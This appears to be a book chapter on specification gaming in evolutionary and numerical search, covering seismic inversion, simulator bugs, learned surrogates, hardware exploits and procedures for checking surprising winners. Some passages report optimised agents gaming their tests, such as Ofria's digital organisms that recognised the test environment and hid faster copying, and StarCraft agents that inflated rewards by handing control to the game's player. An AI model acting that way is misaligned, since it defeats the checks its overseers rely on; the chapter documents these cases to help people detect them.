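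Singh tested the encoding without seismic data, on two artificial mountain fronts with three and seven faults. The data were layer slopes and fault positions at the surface and, for the seven-fault model, down a well. Two geometric rules narrowed the search further. Each fault's first segment had to be longer than the previous fault's, and rock could not slide further than the distance between neighbouring faults. With the rules, the search converged in about 300 iterations instead of about 1,000.

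Some of the resulting cross-sections closely resembled the correct one. Others fitted the measurements almost perfectly but had visibly different faults, even with data from the well. The test was favourable, because the search used the same deformation program that had produced the correct answer and was given the number of faults. Singh concluded that the data were not enough to single out one structure. A geologist can dismiss a pile of polyhedra at a glance, but these answers obeyed the encoded geology, so they would have been much harder to recognise as wrong without the correct answer.

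The next step was to add seismic data. In one experiment, Singh fixed the rock to its correct shape and searched only for the velocities of its five layers. The search came very close to the true values in 100 to 150 evaluations. In practice, though, any mistake in the shape would carry over into the velocities.

A joint search for shape and velocities, with two geological and two seismic objectives, failed. Some runs went beyond 5,000 iterations without producing a geologically meaningful result. Singh blames the larger number of unknowns, the extra objectives and the strong influence of the shape on the velocities. The encoding also made it hard to use information from the data. Seismic images can show that the velocity at some point should be 5% higher, but a candidate stored as layers, faults and slides has no entry for that point, so someone would have to work out which ancient layer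 or movement to change.

Singh therefore went back to a regular grid with one velocity per point. This can represent any structure, including absurd ones, so the geological knowledge had to go elsewhere. The new search used it in three places:

- It drew the random starting velocities from a range that rose with depth.
- It estimated the slope of the layers from each candidate's seismic image and smoothed the velocities along them.
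- It estimated the velocity errors from the curvature of the echoes and corrected at most about half of each error.

The search had two objectives, semblance and differential semblance. Differential semblance adds up the squared differences between neighbouring traces. Singh found that semblance responds strongly to small velocity errors and differential semblance to large ones, so using both can help a search that starts far from the right velocities end close to them. But both objectives reward flat gathers, so one can't be used to check the other, as a wave simulation can be used to check semblance. A velocity map with alternating layers of fast and slow rock could score well on both if it flattened the gathers. Only the smoothing and the starting velocities could guard against such a map.

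On Marmousi, a realistic artificial model, a standard multi-objective algorithm converged poorly even after 3,000 generations. The new algorithm needed 200 to 400 evaluations for a grid of 432 points and 600 to 800 for a grid of 2,700. Singh lists 20,000 evaluations for the earlier Voronoi search, which had at most 200 unknowns. The new algorithm also built parents from the best columns of several candidates, so the improvement cannot all be due to the geological rules. On real data from the North Sea, it recovered good velocities in most places but not around a body of salt, where Singh says the data lacked the necessary information.

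The journal article that followed, *Automatic wave-equation migration velocity inversion using multiobjective evolutionary algorithms* (Singh, Duquet and colleagues, 2008), gives a central role to domain knowledge, for example that velocity increases with depth and varies slowly along layers. Singh and colleagues write that such knowledge makes the problem better behaved and speeds up convergence. They say the method is at least a hundred times faster than other random search methods and about as fast as gradient methods.

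### When a rule excludes the truth

Seismic velocity does not always increase with depth in the mountain fronts that Singh describes as the next target for oil exploration, because faults can push old, fast rock on top of younger, slower rock. A search that required velocity to increase with depth could not return the correct map where this has happened.

The two-layer example from the seismic case shows how large the resulting error can be. If the layers are reversed, a wave spends half a second in rock at 3.0 km/s and then half a second in rock at 2.0 km/s before it reaches a deep reflector. The echo from the boundary between the layers implies a velocity of 3.0 km/s, and the echo from the deep reflector implies a root-mean-square velocity of 2.55 km/s. If velocity may never decrease with depth, no allowed model can match both. The best compromise, giving both velocities equal weight, is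 a uniform 2.77 km/s. That puts the deep reflector at 2.77 km instead of 2.5 km, so a drilling crew would aim about 270 m too deep.

The poor fit is a warning, but it is easy to misread. If the same search fits much better without the rule, the rule may be excluding the correct solution, or the unrestricted search may have found an exploit. The scores alone are not enough to tell which, but a measurement that neither search used, such as the velocity in a well, may settle it.

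An encoding can exclude the correct solution even without an explicit rule. Singh smoothed the correct Marmousi velocity map to imitate grids with different spacings. At 100 to 200 m, the seismic image hardly changed. At 300 to 400 m, the image deteriorated in the complicated parts, and the gathers there were no longer flat, even though the velocities came from the correct map. On a grid this coarse, the map that produces the flattest gathers may do so because its errors compensate for the missing detail.

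A search can safely rule out violations of physical law, such as two atoms at the same point or a lens with a negative edge thickness. Rules that only usually hold are riskier to enforce, because they can exclude good solutions. A hard rule based on what antennas usually look like would have ruled out the one that flew on NASA's ST5. "Velocity increases with depth" describes most rock but not all of it. Singh's grid search used this rule only to choose the starting velocities, and later candidates could depart from it if the data favoured them. This allows exceptions but offers less protection, because selection can also lead the population from a sensible start to an exploit. A mild penalty is a compromise between enforcing a rule throughout the search and applying it only at the start.

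Anyone who uses the result also needs to know which rules the search contained. Boschetti and Moresi (2001), in *Interactive inversion in geosciences*, point out that automatic methods hide their users' assumptions but do not remove them. The starting model, the shapes that the encoding allows and the smoothness requirement all help select one answer from the infinitely many that fit the data. Many of these choices suit the mathematics better than the geology, and someone who treats the program as a black box cannot judge whether they suit the site.

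### An expert's ranking as the score

Boschetti and Moresi proposed replacing the written rules with the expert's judgment. Their algorithm produces ten candidates, simulates each one and shows the results side by side as short animations. A geologist ranks them, and the ranking determines how many offspring each candidate has. The algorithm needs no change because it already used only the order of the scores. The geologist can reject an absurd candidate without defining absurdity, and can make an exception when one is justified.

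The first test used an artificial problem about heat flow under the Earth's crust. The task was to find eight unknowns, including the thickness of two layers of crust and the viscosity of the mantle below, that reproduced a given cross-section. An expert judged how closely each result resembled the target and whether the rock had evolved in a believable way. After eight generations, or about 80 simulations, the best result was comparable to that of an ordinary numerical search of the same size. This was a good result for the expert, because the numerical search had perfect temperature readings at every depth, which no real project would have.

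The second test came from a real modelling job. A team needed a simulation of stretched rock that would form three evenly spaced faults, and finding one by trial and error had taken 90% of a two-week project. An operator who had not worked on the project found a suitable one with the interactive method in eight generations. Each generation took two hours of computing, and the ranking took the operator only a few minutes. The last generation also showed what controlled the result, because three models with similar faults differed only in the thickness of the top layer.

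These two tests are small, and the method is limited by how much work a person can do. Because people get tired, Boschetti and Moresi recommend populations of 10 to 20 and runs of no more than a few tens of generations. The Picrocol run evaluated each score 20,000 times. At ten seconds per candidate, a geologist would need about 56 hours to look at that many candidates. A user can also steer the search too firmly and stop it from exploring other regions.

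The display affects the ranking as well. The users judged coloured images, and the choice of colours made some features easier to notice and others harder. An expert's judgement is therefore also a proxy, and a candidate can rank highly because it looks right on the screen. Looking at a model also cannot supply information that the data lack. In the heat-flow test, the best candidates had lost one of the two layers of crust, because the total thickness affected the picture strongly and the division between the layers affected it very little. *Comparison between interactive (subjective) and traditional (numerical) inversion by genetic algorithms* (2000), a conference paper that made the same kind of comparison, concludes that expertise can partly compensate for missing constraints.

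Boschetti and Moresi also acknowledge that an expert's strong preconceptions can hide valid alternatives. They hope that the random candidates will suggest some, and they propose combining the rankings of several people, such as a geologist and a geophysicist.

For larger problems, they suggest using a numerical score to make sure that candidates fit the data and an expert to discard those that make no geological sense. The expert has to look often enough to catch an exploit before it takes over the population. Checking the ten highest-scoring candidates every five generations would mean viewing 400 candidates in a run of 200 generations, which takes a little over an hour at ten seconds each.

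## Testing the simulator and the test bench

An expert who ranks simulated candidates can reject one that looks absurd. But if the simulator gets the physics wrong, a candidate that would fail in reality can still win, even with a sensible score and well-chosen constraints. Testing on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but a candidate may depend on something in the laboratory that will be missing when people use it elsewhere.

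### How a time step can create energy

A physics simulator advances time in small steps. Euler's method, the simplest rule for computing them, assumes that an object's velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step.

Suppose a 1 kg weight hangs in space on a spring with a stiffness of 1 newton per metre. Someone pulls it out by 1 metre and lets go. With no friction, its total energy should stay at 0.5 joules. The spring's pull gives the weight an acceleration of −x, where x is its position, so a jump of h seconds works like this:

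new position = x + h × v

new velocity = v − h × x

With jumps of half a second, the method gives these results.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Energy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | −1.00 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | −1.38 | 0.98 |
| 2.0 | −0.44 | −1.50 | 1.22 |

The first jump shows the error most clearly. The weight picks up speed but doesn't move, because the method uses its starting velocity of zero for the whole half second. The spring stays fully stretched and keeps all its stored energy, so the weight's energy of motion is added to the total instead of being drawn from the spring. Putting the two update rules into the formula for total energy, (x² + v²)/2, shows that every jump multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + h².

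Shorter jumps greatly reduce the error. Over ten simulated seconds, the energy grows 87-fold with jumps of 0.5 seconds, 2.7-fold with jumps of 0.1 seconds and by about 10% with jumps of 0.01 seconds. But the error also depends on how fast the object moves. If a stiffer spring makes the weight oscillate ω times as fast, each jump of h seconds multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)². With jumps of 0.01 seconds, the energy of a weight that oscillates ten times as fast grows about 21,000-fold in the same ten seconds, even though the simulator calculates 63 positions for every oscillation.

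A simulator can handle ordinary movements well and quick ones very badly. Karl Sims encountered this problem when he evolved swimming creatures. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the simulator's accumulated errors gave them enough free energy to swim at unrealistic speeds. Small parts suit this exploit because the same force shakes a light object faster than a heavy one.

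One easy improvement is to update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to update the position. In the half-second example, the energy then oscillates between 0.4 and 0.67 joules and never rises above that range. This removes the steady supply of energy that selection could use, although the simulation is still not accurate.

### Collisions and overflowing numbers

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different part of the code, the collision routine. When they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, an error in the routine threw them into the air.

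In a later project, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step according to the number of cells in the robot, with longer steps for smaller robots. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

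As a rough estimate, a cell falling at 1 metre per second can sink 1 mm into the simulated ground in a one-millisecond step and 1 cm in a ten-millisecond step. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy of the push grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply up to 100 times as much energy. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the time step was calculated. The original rule had let candidates influence the accuracy of their own test. A designer can avoid this by using the same step for every candidate, short enough for the most demanding one.

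In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to develop software for controlling the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. An aircraft hooks a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to it. Feldt expected a slow search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, Feldt suspected the simulator. Some candidates produced a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored number rolled over to zero. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, so these candidates received nearly perfect scores.

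The size of an overflow error depends on how the program stores numbers. An unsigned 16-bit integer can hold values up to 65,535, so 65,536 becomes 0 and 70,000 becomes 4,464. Lehman and colleagues call the bug a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become infinite when they overflow, so Feldt's program may have converted the force to an integer. In either case, a simple calculation would have exposed the false scores. Stopping a 10-tonne aircraft from 60 metres per second within 100 metres takes an average force of 180,000 newtons, however the brakes apply it.

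An unusually slow search can also reveal a fault. Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved controllers for a simulated robot arm, and after a change to the simulator, the search took five times as long. The change had disabled the arm's main motor, but the evolved controllers still reached their targets by whipping the elbow round to turn the whole arm.

A simulator can still have exploitable bugs after years of ordinary use. In the video game Q\*bert, an evolved player found a sequence of moves that kept adding points without advancing to the next level. It scored nearly a million points, when the previous record was around 24,000. People had been playing the game for decades, but the original developers didn't know about the bug.

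### Simulators learned from data

A surrogate is a fast approximate model that replaces a slow simulation. Many surrogates are neural networks trained on examples rather than programmed with explicit physics, so reading the code won't reveal their faults. They are most reliable near their training data, but a search for unusually good candidates tends to leave that region.

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The network learned from 10,000 games played at random. They then used CMA-ES to evolve a small controller inside the imitation, with survival time as the score. In early experiments, the controller exploited a loophole that the real game did not have. It found ways to move that kept the monsters from firing, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could move in a way that made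 the fireball disappear.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The learned game was only approximate, and the controller could read the game's internal memory, which a player of the real game cannot do. As a remedy, they made the learned game less predictable. The network calculates probabilities for what may happen next, and a setting called temperature determines how randomly it chooses among the possibilities. The table gives average survival in time steps, with a maximum of 2,100.

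| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with the best scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was not really responsible for this. The monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever it did, so selection could not favor dodging fireballs.

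The same failure occurs when engineers use surrogates to design physical objects. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed glider wings with a gradient method instead of an evolutionary one. Their surrogate, NeuralFoil, is about a thousand times faster than XFoil, the simulator it learned from. In a task that rewarded landing in a short distance, the optimiser produced a wing section whose upper surface crossed its lower one. Its predicted objective value, which the optimiser was minimising, was 17% lower than that of the best sensible wing. XFoil couldn't find a solution for 92% of the flight conditions near the glider's path, so the wing's true performance remained unknown.

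NeuralFoil also gives each prediction a confidence score, which was almost zero for the crossed wing. When Affinita and colleagues required a score of at least 0.6 wherever the glider flew, the optimiser returned a normal wing, and the typical prediction error was 3.5%. Average accuracy is a much weaker safeguard. *ShapeBench* (2026), a set of aerodynamic design tasks, includes a surrogate for cars with an average error of about 2.4%. That average is for ordinary test cars and does not limit the error for the car a search selects.

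In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors ruin a search. They were designing patterned metal surfaces that block or pass certain radio frequencies. Each pattern was an 18 by 18 grid of pixels, and a symmetry rule limited the possibilities to about 35 trillion. They trained the surrogate on 10,000 random patterns, which took about two months to simulate.

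Xue and colleagues searched with particle swarm optimisation, a relative of evolutionary search in which candidates move through the space of designs. In the standard version, each candidate moves towards the best design it has found so far and the best found by any candidate. The researchers ran each version of the search 100 times and checked the results with an accurate solver. The table shows how many runs produced a design that met the target.

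| Version of the search | Blocking a band | Passing a band |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with a shared best design | 10% | 0% |
| Surrogate, without a shared best design | 28% | 99% |
| Accurate solver, without a shared best design | 79% | 100% |

In most of the standard runs, the surrogate predicted an excellent result. One design with a falsely good score could become the shared best and attract the whole swarm, much as one exploit can take over an evolving population. Removing the shared best helped a lot with one task and only modestly with the other. Some of the improvement may have come from the accurate solver having more distinct designs to check, because the swarm kept moving.

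Xue and colleagues also used a physical law to detect bad predictions. For a thin surface like this one, the transmitted wave must equal the incoming wave plus the reflected wave. The surrogate predicts transmission and reflection separately, so if its predictions violate this law, at least one must be wrong. The size of the mismatch tracked the true error about as well as disagreement among ten separately trained networks did, but required only one network. A search that combined this check with occasional runs of the accurate solver succeeded more than half the time, with about a tenth of the computation needed to use the accurate solver throughout. However, some wrong predictions still satisfy the law, such as a prediction that a solid sheet of metal transmits everything and reflects nothing.

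### False low energies in learned atomic models

Searches for new crystals and molecules face this problem on a large scale. Chemists can calculate the energy of an arrangement of atoms with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method, but it is slow. Machine-learned interatomic potentials are surrogates trained on databases of DFT results.

The carbon search that put every atom at one point used an older energy model, but machine-learned potentials can have similar flaws. *Autonomous thermodynamically informed database generation for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) uses the term "holes" for structures, usually with atoms impossibly close together, to which the model assigns far too low an energy. *Improving robustness and training efficiency of machine-learned potentials* (2025) traces one such fault, a false attraction between lithium atoms at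 very short distances, to the training data. Ordinary simulations rarely push atoms very close together, so the data contained few examples of the strong repulsion that results. Adding a standard formula for short-range repulsion removed the false attraction. A rule against short distances would be simpler, but the paper on database generation notes that atoms do come close together at high pressures and temperatures.

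A hole in a simulator matters only if the search can reach it and the solutions there score better than the alternatives. In *Benchmarking empirical and machine-learned interatomic potentials using phase diagram predictions for Lead* (2026), one machine-learned potential produced structures with some atoms 1.3 to 1.7 ångströms apart, less than half the normal spacing in lead. These structures were only local optima and never appeared in the study's broader sampling of possible arrangements, so the holes must have been very small.

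Marcial, Chaudhary and colleagues tested 12 general-purpose potentials in full evolutionary searches, with 100 candidates over 100 generations (*Performance of universal machine learning potentials in global optimization*, 2026). For most of the compounds, searches with nearly all the potentials found the known best structure. One search also found a new structure for a compound of magnesium, boron and carbon that was more stable than the previous best according to every DFT method they tried.

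All 12 potentials failed on silver perchlorate. In the real crystal, four oxygen atoms surround each chlorine atom, but the searches returned structures that contained separate oxygen molecules. Eleven of the potentials gave these false structures energies 157 to 221 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the real one, and the twelfth gave a difference of about 10,000 meV per atom. Typical errors in ranking ordinary crystals were between 3 and 22 meV per atom. Marcial and colleagues conclude that the potentials had not learned enough about molecular oxygen. The agreement among the potentials was weak evidence that the false structures were more stable, because most of the potentials were trained on overlapping databases.

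A false winner can also look reasonable. Pitfield, Christiansen and Hammer (2025), in *Active Δ-learning with universal potentials for global structure optimization*, searched for the lowest-energy clusters of silver and sulphur, using three potentials and five cluster sizes. The potentials gave the wrong cluster the lowest energy in 9 of the 15 combinations. For the largest size, all three wrong clusters followed some chemical logic, but their energies were at least about 1 electronvolt too high. The team ran DFT on some candidates and used the results to correct the potential during the search. With their best search method, more than 80% of runs then found the right structure for the largest cluster.

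That remedy relies on DFT being right where the potential is wrong. In *VibroML*, Gouvêa and Rignanese (2026) describe a case where both were wrong. A random search on lithium fluoride found a structure with severely overlapping atoms and an energy 14 electronvolts per atom below that of the starting crystal. The best realistic structure was 0.3 below. DFT gave the overlapping structure an even lower energy, 15 below. They think the likely cause is a simplification in DFT that replaces each atom's inner electrons with an approximate formula, which can fail at very short distances. The learned potential had reproduced this error. An older potential, trained mainly on ordinary structures, correctly predicted repulsion.

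The team's genetic algorithm didn't find this hole, which lies behind a large energy barrier. But anyone who found it and followed the usual advice to check the winner with DFT would have got a false confirmation. A second simulator is a good check only if it is likely to make different mistakes. Marcial and colleagues show how changing the method can help. One version of DFT rated a new structure for sodium cyanamide slightly more stable, by 1.9 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, while all the others they tried rated it less stable, by 16 to 56 thousandths. For lithium fluoride, the size of the number was enough to raise suspicion, since 14 electronvolts per atom is about three times the energy that holds the real crystal together.

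### Testing on real hardware

Physical testing rules out winners that break the laws of physics, because real objects can't gain energy from a rounding error or occupy the same space. But a laboratory also contains influences that a simulator lacks unless someone programs them, such as the temperature of the room and the computer on the next bench. Selection favours designs that use any of these influences to raise their score.

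Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. Lehman and colleagues, summarising Thompson's published work, report that the circuit worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory where it evolved and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Thompson then disabled the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, expecting no effect, but performance got worse. Those parts had apparently been influencing the circuit through electromagnetic coupling.

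In an experiment described in 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal. The candidate circuits were made of real transistors joined by programmable switches. One successful circuit turned out to be a radio receiver that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, with the wiring on the circuit board acting as an aerial.

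The output did oscillate, so the measurement was correct. The unwritten constraint was that the circuit should produce the oscillation itself, and a recording of the output can't show where a signal comes from. A short recording makes the test even weaker. For example, a 10-millisecond recording can't reliably separate two frequencies less than about 100 cycles per second apart, and a signal that drifts or stops a few seconds later can look steady. Switching off the nearby computers, or putting the circuit in a shielded metal box, would have revealed that the oscillation depended on an outside signal.

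A solution that uses physics in an unplanned way can still be a good one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to reach a light. Many of the robots got there by spinning in loops instead of steering towards it. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds than the textbook solution and coped better with small differences between robots. It didn't depend on conditions specific to the experiment, whereas Thompson's circuit needed one particular chip.

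A test bench made of software can have the same weakness. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. The system measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop copying. When Ofria randomised the inputs, some organisms used their speed-raising tricks only part of the time, so they sometimes passed the test and then copied faster outside it. He solved the problem by measuring copying speeds in the main environment.

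### From simulation to reality

Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the loss of performance when a controller moves from simulation to hardware. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with different amounts of random noise. The controllers worked best on the real robot when the simulated noise was close to the real level, and worse when there was too little or too much. Jakobi later proposed randomising every feature of a simulation that the finished behaviour should not depend on.

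Noise works by making precise exploits unreliable. Suppose a trick scores 100 points at one exact level of friction and nothing at any other, while an ordinary walk scores 30 at every level. In a simulation with fixed friction, the trick may win. If each candidate's score is averaged over 20 levels, including that one, the trick scores 5 and the walk still scores 30. As with Jakobi's robot, adding randomness to the learned fireball game helped only up to a point. The real score improved up to a temperature of 1.15 and then fell. But noise can't remove an exploit that works across the whole range, such as a collision bug that appears at every level of friction.

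The transferability method, which Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux published in 2013, makes agreement with reality a second objective. The search tests a few candidates on the real robot and measures how far each one's behaviour differs from the simulation. A surrogate model uses these results to estimate the difference for the other candidates. Selection then favours candidates that score well in simulation and are likely to behave the same way in reality. This steers the search away from regions where the simulator is inaccurate, without anyone having to identify them, but some of the best designs may lie in those regions. Selection can also exploit errors in the surrogate, so the finalists still need real trials.

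Another approach is to generate many solutions in simulation and choose among them by testing on real hardware. Cully and colleagues evolved a large collection of different walks for a simulated six-legged robot. When the real robot was damaged, it tried a few of them, using the results to choose which to try next. In under two minutes, it found a way to walk.

Robotics engineers now combine these ideas. They measure what they can, such as masses, friction and motor delays, and randomise what they can't measure well. They then test on hardware and use any differences from the simulation to improve the simulator before searching again. Ha and Schmidhuber recommend a similar loop for complex tasks, in which each new controller plays the real game to supply new training data. Pitfield and colleagues did much the same with atoms, using DFT in place of the real world.

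### A test list

Most of these faults would show up in a few simple tests, run before the search and again whenever the simulator or equipment changes.

1. Check the energy balance. Switch off a candidate's motors, remove outside forces and add up its energy over time. The total may fall through friction, but it should never rise. With the motors on, the energy gained should not exceed the work they do. Use quick movements and light parts as well as typical ones, since the integration error grows with speed.

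2. Shorten the time step. Run the same candidates again with steps half as long and a tenth as long. The scores should settle towards a fixed value, and a candidate whose advantage shrinks as the steps get shorter is probably exploiting the simulator. Repeat this test after changing the physical model. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) suggests that simulations often crash because a learned potential produces false forces that change too quickly for a step chosen with realistic forces in mind.

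3. Try extreme inputs. Include the largest forces, the shortest distances and the most distant positions that the encoding allows. The program should stop with an error when a number overflows, and the evaluator should count that as a failure by the candidate. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board, an evolved player won many games by placing its first piece so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

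4. Change the surroundings. Move a circuit to another chip, warm the room, switch off nearby equipment and record the output for seconds instead of milliseconds. For a simulated candidate, vary the friction, the starting position and the order of the tests, and repeat the calculation with a solver that uses a different method. Some loss of performance is normal. A collapse means that the candidate depends on whatever changed, and the designer then has to decide whether that condition will hold wherever people use the design.

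## Deciding whether a surprising winner is real

Testing the simulator and the equipment removes many exploits, but someone still has to judge the winner at the end of the run. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Babak Hodjat in which the task was to build a multiplexer, a switch that uses a few address inputs to choose which of several data inputs to pass on. The search returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested a solution on every possible combination of inputs, and it got all of them right.

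Hodjat's search found small solutions because the software that ran the rules evaluated them in a fixed order, which made it possible to use fewer rules. Suppose a multiplexer has two address inputs and four data inputs, each of which is on or off. If the rules have no order, a complete set needs eight of them, two for each data input. If the first matching rule decides the output, five are enough: four for the cases where the chosen input is on, and a last one that turns the output off in every other case.

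Someone judging a surprising winner can mistakenly accept an exploit or reject a real discovery. Stricter checks make the first mistake less likely but the second more likely.

### Warning signs

Some results deserve a closer look before anyone celebrates. None of the signs below is proof of an exploit.

A sudden jump or a perfect score can be a sign of gaming, but a perfect score can also be genuine. GenProg's broken programs all got perfect scores at once after one of them deleted the answer files. Laura Grabowski and colleagues got a genuine perfect score when they evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms couldn't sense the end of the trail, so the experimenters expected even the best to go one step too far, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

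**A near-perfect score early in the run** can mean that the winner exploits a flaw in the simulation. The aircraft brake with the overflowing force is the clearest case. Early success can also mean that the problem is easier than it looked. For example, the light-seeking robots could succeed by spinning in loops, which a very large share of the possible controllers produce, while few controllers have the delicate balance that the textbook solution needs.

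**Parameters at their limits.** The quickest test is to move the limit, run the search again and see whether the winner moves with it.

**A solution may score higher than a known correct answer.** In an inverse problem, this shows that the scoring function is flawed, as it was for the seismic maps that outscored the true one. In a design problem, a higher score isn't in itself a sign of a flaw, because the known answer is only the best so far and the search is meant to beat it.

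An exploit can also show none of these signs. Dharna and colleagues describe an early experiment with StarCraft II agents in which training seemed to be going well because rewards rose steadily. When the researchers watched the agents, they saw them leaving the area where the learning program controlled them. This gave control of the army to the game's built-in player, which was fairly good at winning battles.

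### Cheapest checks first

It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, so that fewer candidates need the more demanding ones. The usual order is as follows.

1. Look at the solution itself. Watch the movement, read the program or draw the design to scale. For a circuit, this means looking at the signal. Bird and Layzell's evolved radio had a near-perfect score because the fitness function sampled its output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. An oscilloscope showed that the frequency was fluctuating rapidly.

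2. Perturb it. Change each parameter by about 1%, then vary the starting conditions. A score that depends on a numerical coincidence will collapse, but a tall creature that falls over will still fall over if it is 1% shorter. A collapse isn't always a sign of an exploit either, since a real design can be too sensitive to manufacture.

3. Score it on data the search never used. Hodjat's team could test every case, which amounts to a proof. A multiplexer with two address inputs has six inputs in all and 64 possible cases. With four address inputs there are about a million cases, and with five there are 137 billion, so a large one needs a random sample. If 10,000 random cases produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

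4. Recompute the score with a finer or independent model. This can take minutes or weeks, depending on the model.

5. Show it to an expert, and ask for the reason behind any objection as well as the verdict.

6. Build it. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020), in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments*, give an idea of the possible cost. Their program needed about five hours on one processor core to find a certain optical experiment, and the laboratory demonstration came more than three years later.

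The order isn't fixed. If a prototype is a piece of bent wire, building it may be quicker than finding an expert.

The third check also shows that whether a winner counts as real depends on the purpose of the search. Grabowski's organism stopped after a fixed number of steps, so it would have stopped in the wrong place on a longer or shorter trail. Counting steps is an elegant solution if every trail has the same length, but the organism has only memorised the answer if the aim was to find the end of any trail.

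### How much confidence a pass gives

Suppose one record-breaking winner in ten is genuine, and each check passes 95% of genuine results and 10% of exploits. The table shows what happens to 1,000 such winners over three checks. It assumes the checks are independent, so an exploit that passes one is no more likely to pass the next.

| Stage | Genuine results left | Exploits left | Share that is genuine |
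|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one pass | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| After two passes | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| After three passes | 86 | 1 | 99% |

When about one winner in ten is genuine, a winner that passes a check that catches nine exploits out of ten is only slightly more likely to be genuine than not, because the exploits the check misses are almost as numerous as the genuine results. If only one winner in a hundred is genuine, a winner has a 9% chance of being genuine after passing one such check and a 48% chance after passing two.

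Running the quicker check first also saves time. In the table, only 185 of the 1,000 winners reach the second check. If the first check takes an hour per winner and the second takes 100 hours, this order takes 19,500 hours in total. The reverse order takes about 100,000 hours and leaves the same 99 winners.

These percentages are illustrative. A designer can estimate the real pass rates by running a check on known good designs and on deliberately bad ones, such as the candidates from the audit before the run. At 51% confidence, building a prototype is worthwhile on average if a genuine result is worth more than about twice what the prototype costs.

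### Checks that share an assumption

The jump from 51% to 91% depends on the two checks being independent. If the second check misses every exploit that the first one missed, all 90 exploits remain and the confidence stays at about 51%, however many times someone repeats the check. If half of them pass the second check, the confidence rises to only 67%.

The overlapping atoms in lithium fluoride are an extreme case, because the learned potential had copied its error from DFT, the method normally used as the check. Checks often share errors with the search in less obvious ways. Test data from the search's own simulator will contain the same false physics. An expert who watches an animation from that simulator may notice a strange movement, but can't see that the program miscalculated a force.

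Listing the software, data and assumptions behind each check can reveal where checks overlap. If two checks rely on the same thing, and that thing could have produced the high score, they count as one check against that possibility. A check based on a different principle, such as adding up the energy in a simulation that was scored on speed, usually adds more evidence than another run of the same test.

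Two experts may also both reject a winner because it breaks a rule of thumb they both learned. Their agreement is then hardly stronger evidence than one expert's opinion.

### Walking without feet

A strange appearance is weaker evidence of an exploit than it seems. Suppose that 90% of exploits look wrong to an expert, but so do half of all genuine record-breakers, since a design that beats every known one may well look unlike them. Of the 1,000 winners above, 810 exploits and 50 genuine designs would then look wrong. The chance that a winner is genuine falls only from 10% to about 6% when it looks strange, and rejecting every strange-looking winner would discard half of the genuine ones.

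The six-legged robot produced a strange result that was worth having. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used an evolutionary method called MAP-Elites, which looks for the best solution of each type instead of a single winner. They defined the types by the share of time each foot touched the ground, with five levels per foot, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 possible types of walk. After 40 million simulated trials, the search had found a walk for about 13,000 of them.

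The team had assumed that the simulated robot could not walk without any of its six feet ever touching the ground, but according to Lehman and colleagues, the search found a way. When the researchers watched the video, they saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows.

A robot can move across flat ground without using its feet and break no law of physics, as long as it pushes against the ground with some other part of its body. The measurement recorded only foot contact, so pushing with the elbows counted as no contact.

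The collection was meant to prepare the robot for damage, so such a walk could help even though it looks useless for an intact robot. Cully and colleagues found that a standard hand-designed walk slowed from 0.24 metres per second to about 0.04 when the real robot had a damaged or missing leg. Walks from the collection reached typical speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second in the same conditions. If the team had kept only walks that looked sensible on six good legs, the robot would have had fewer to try once damaged.

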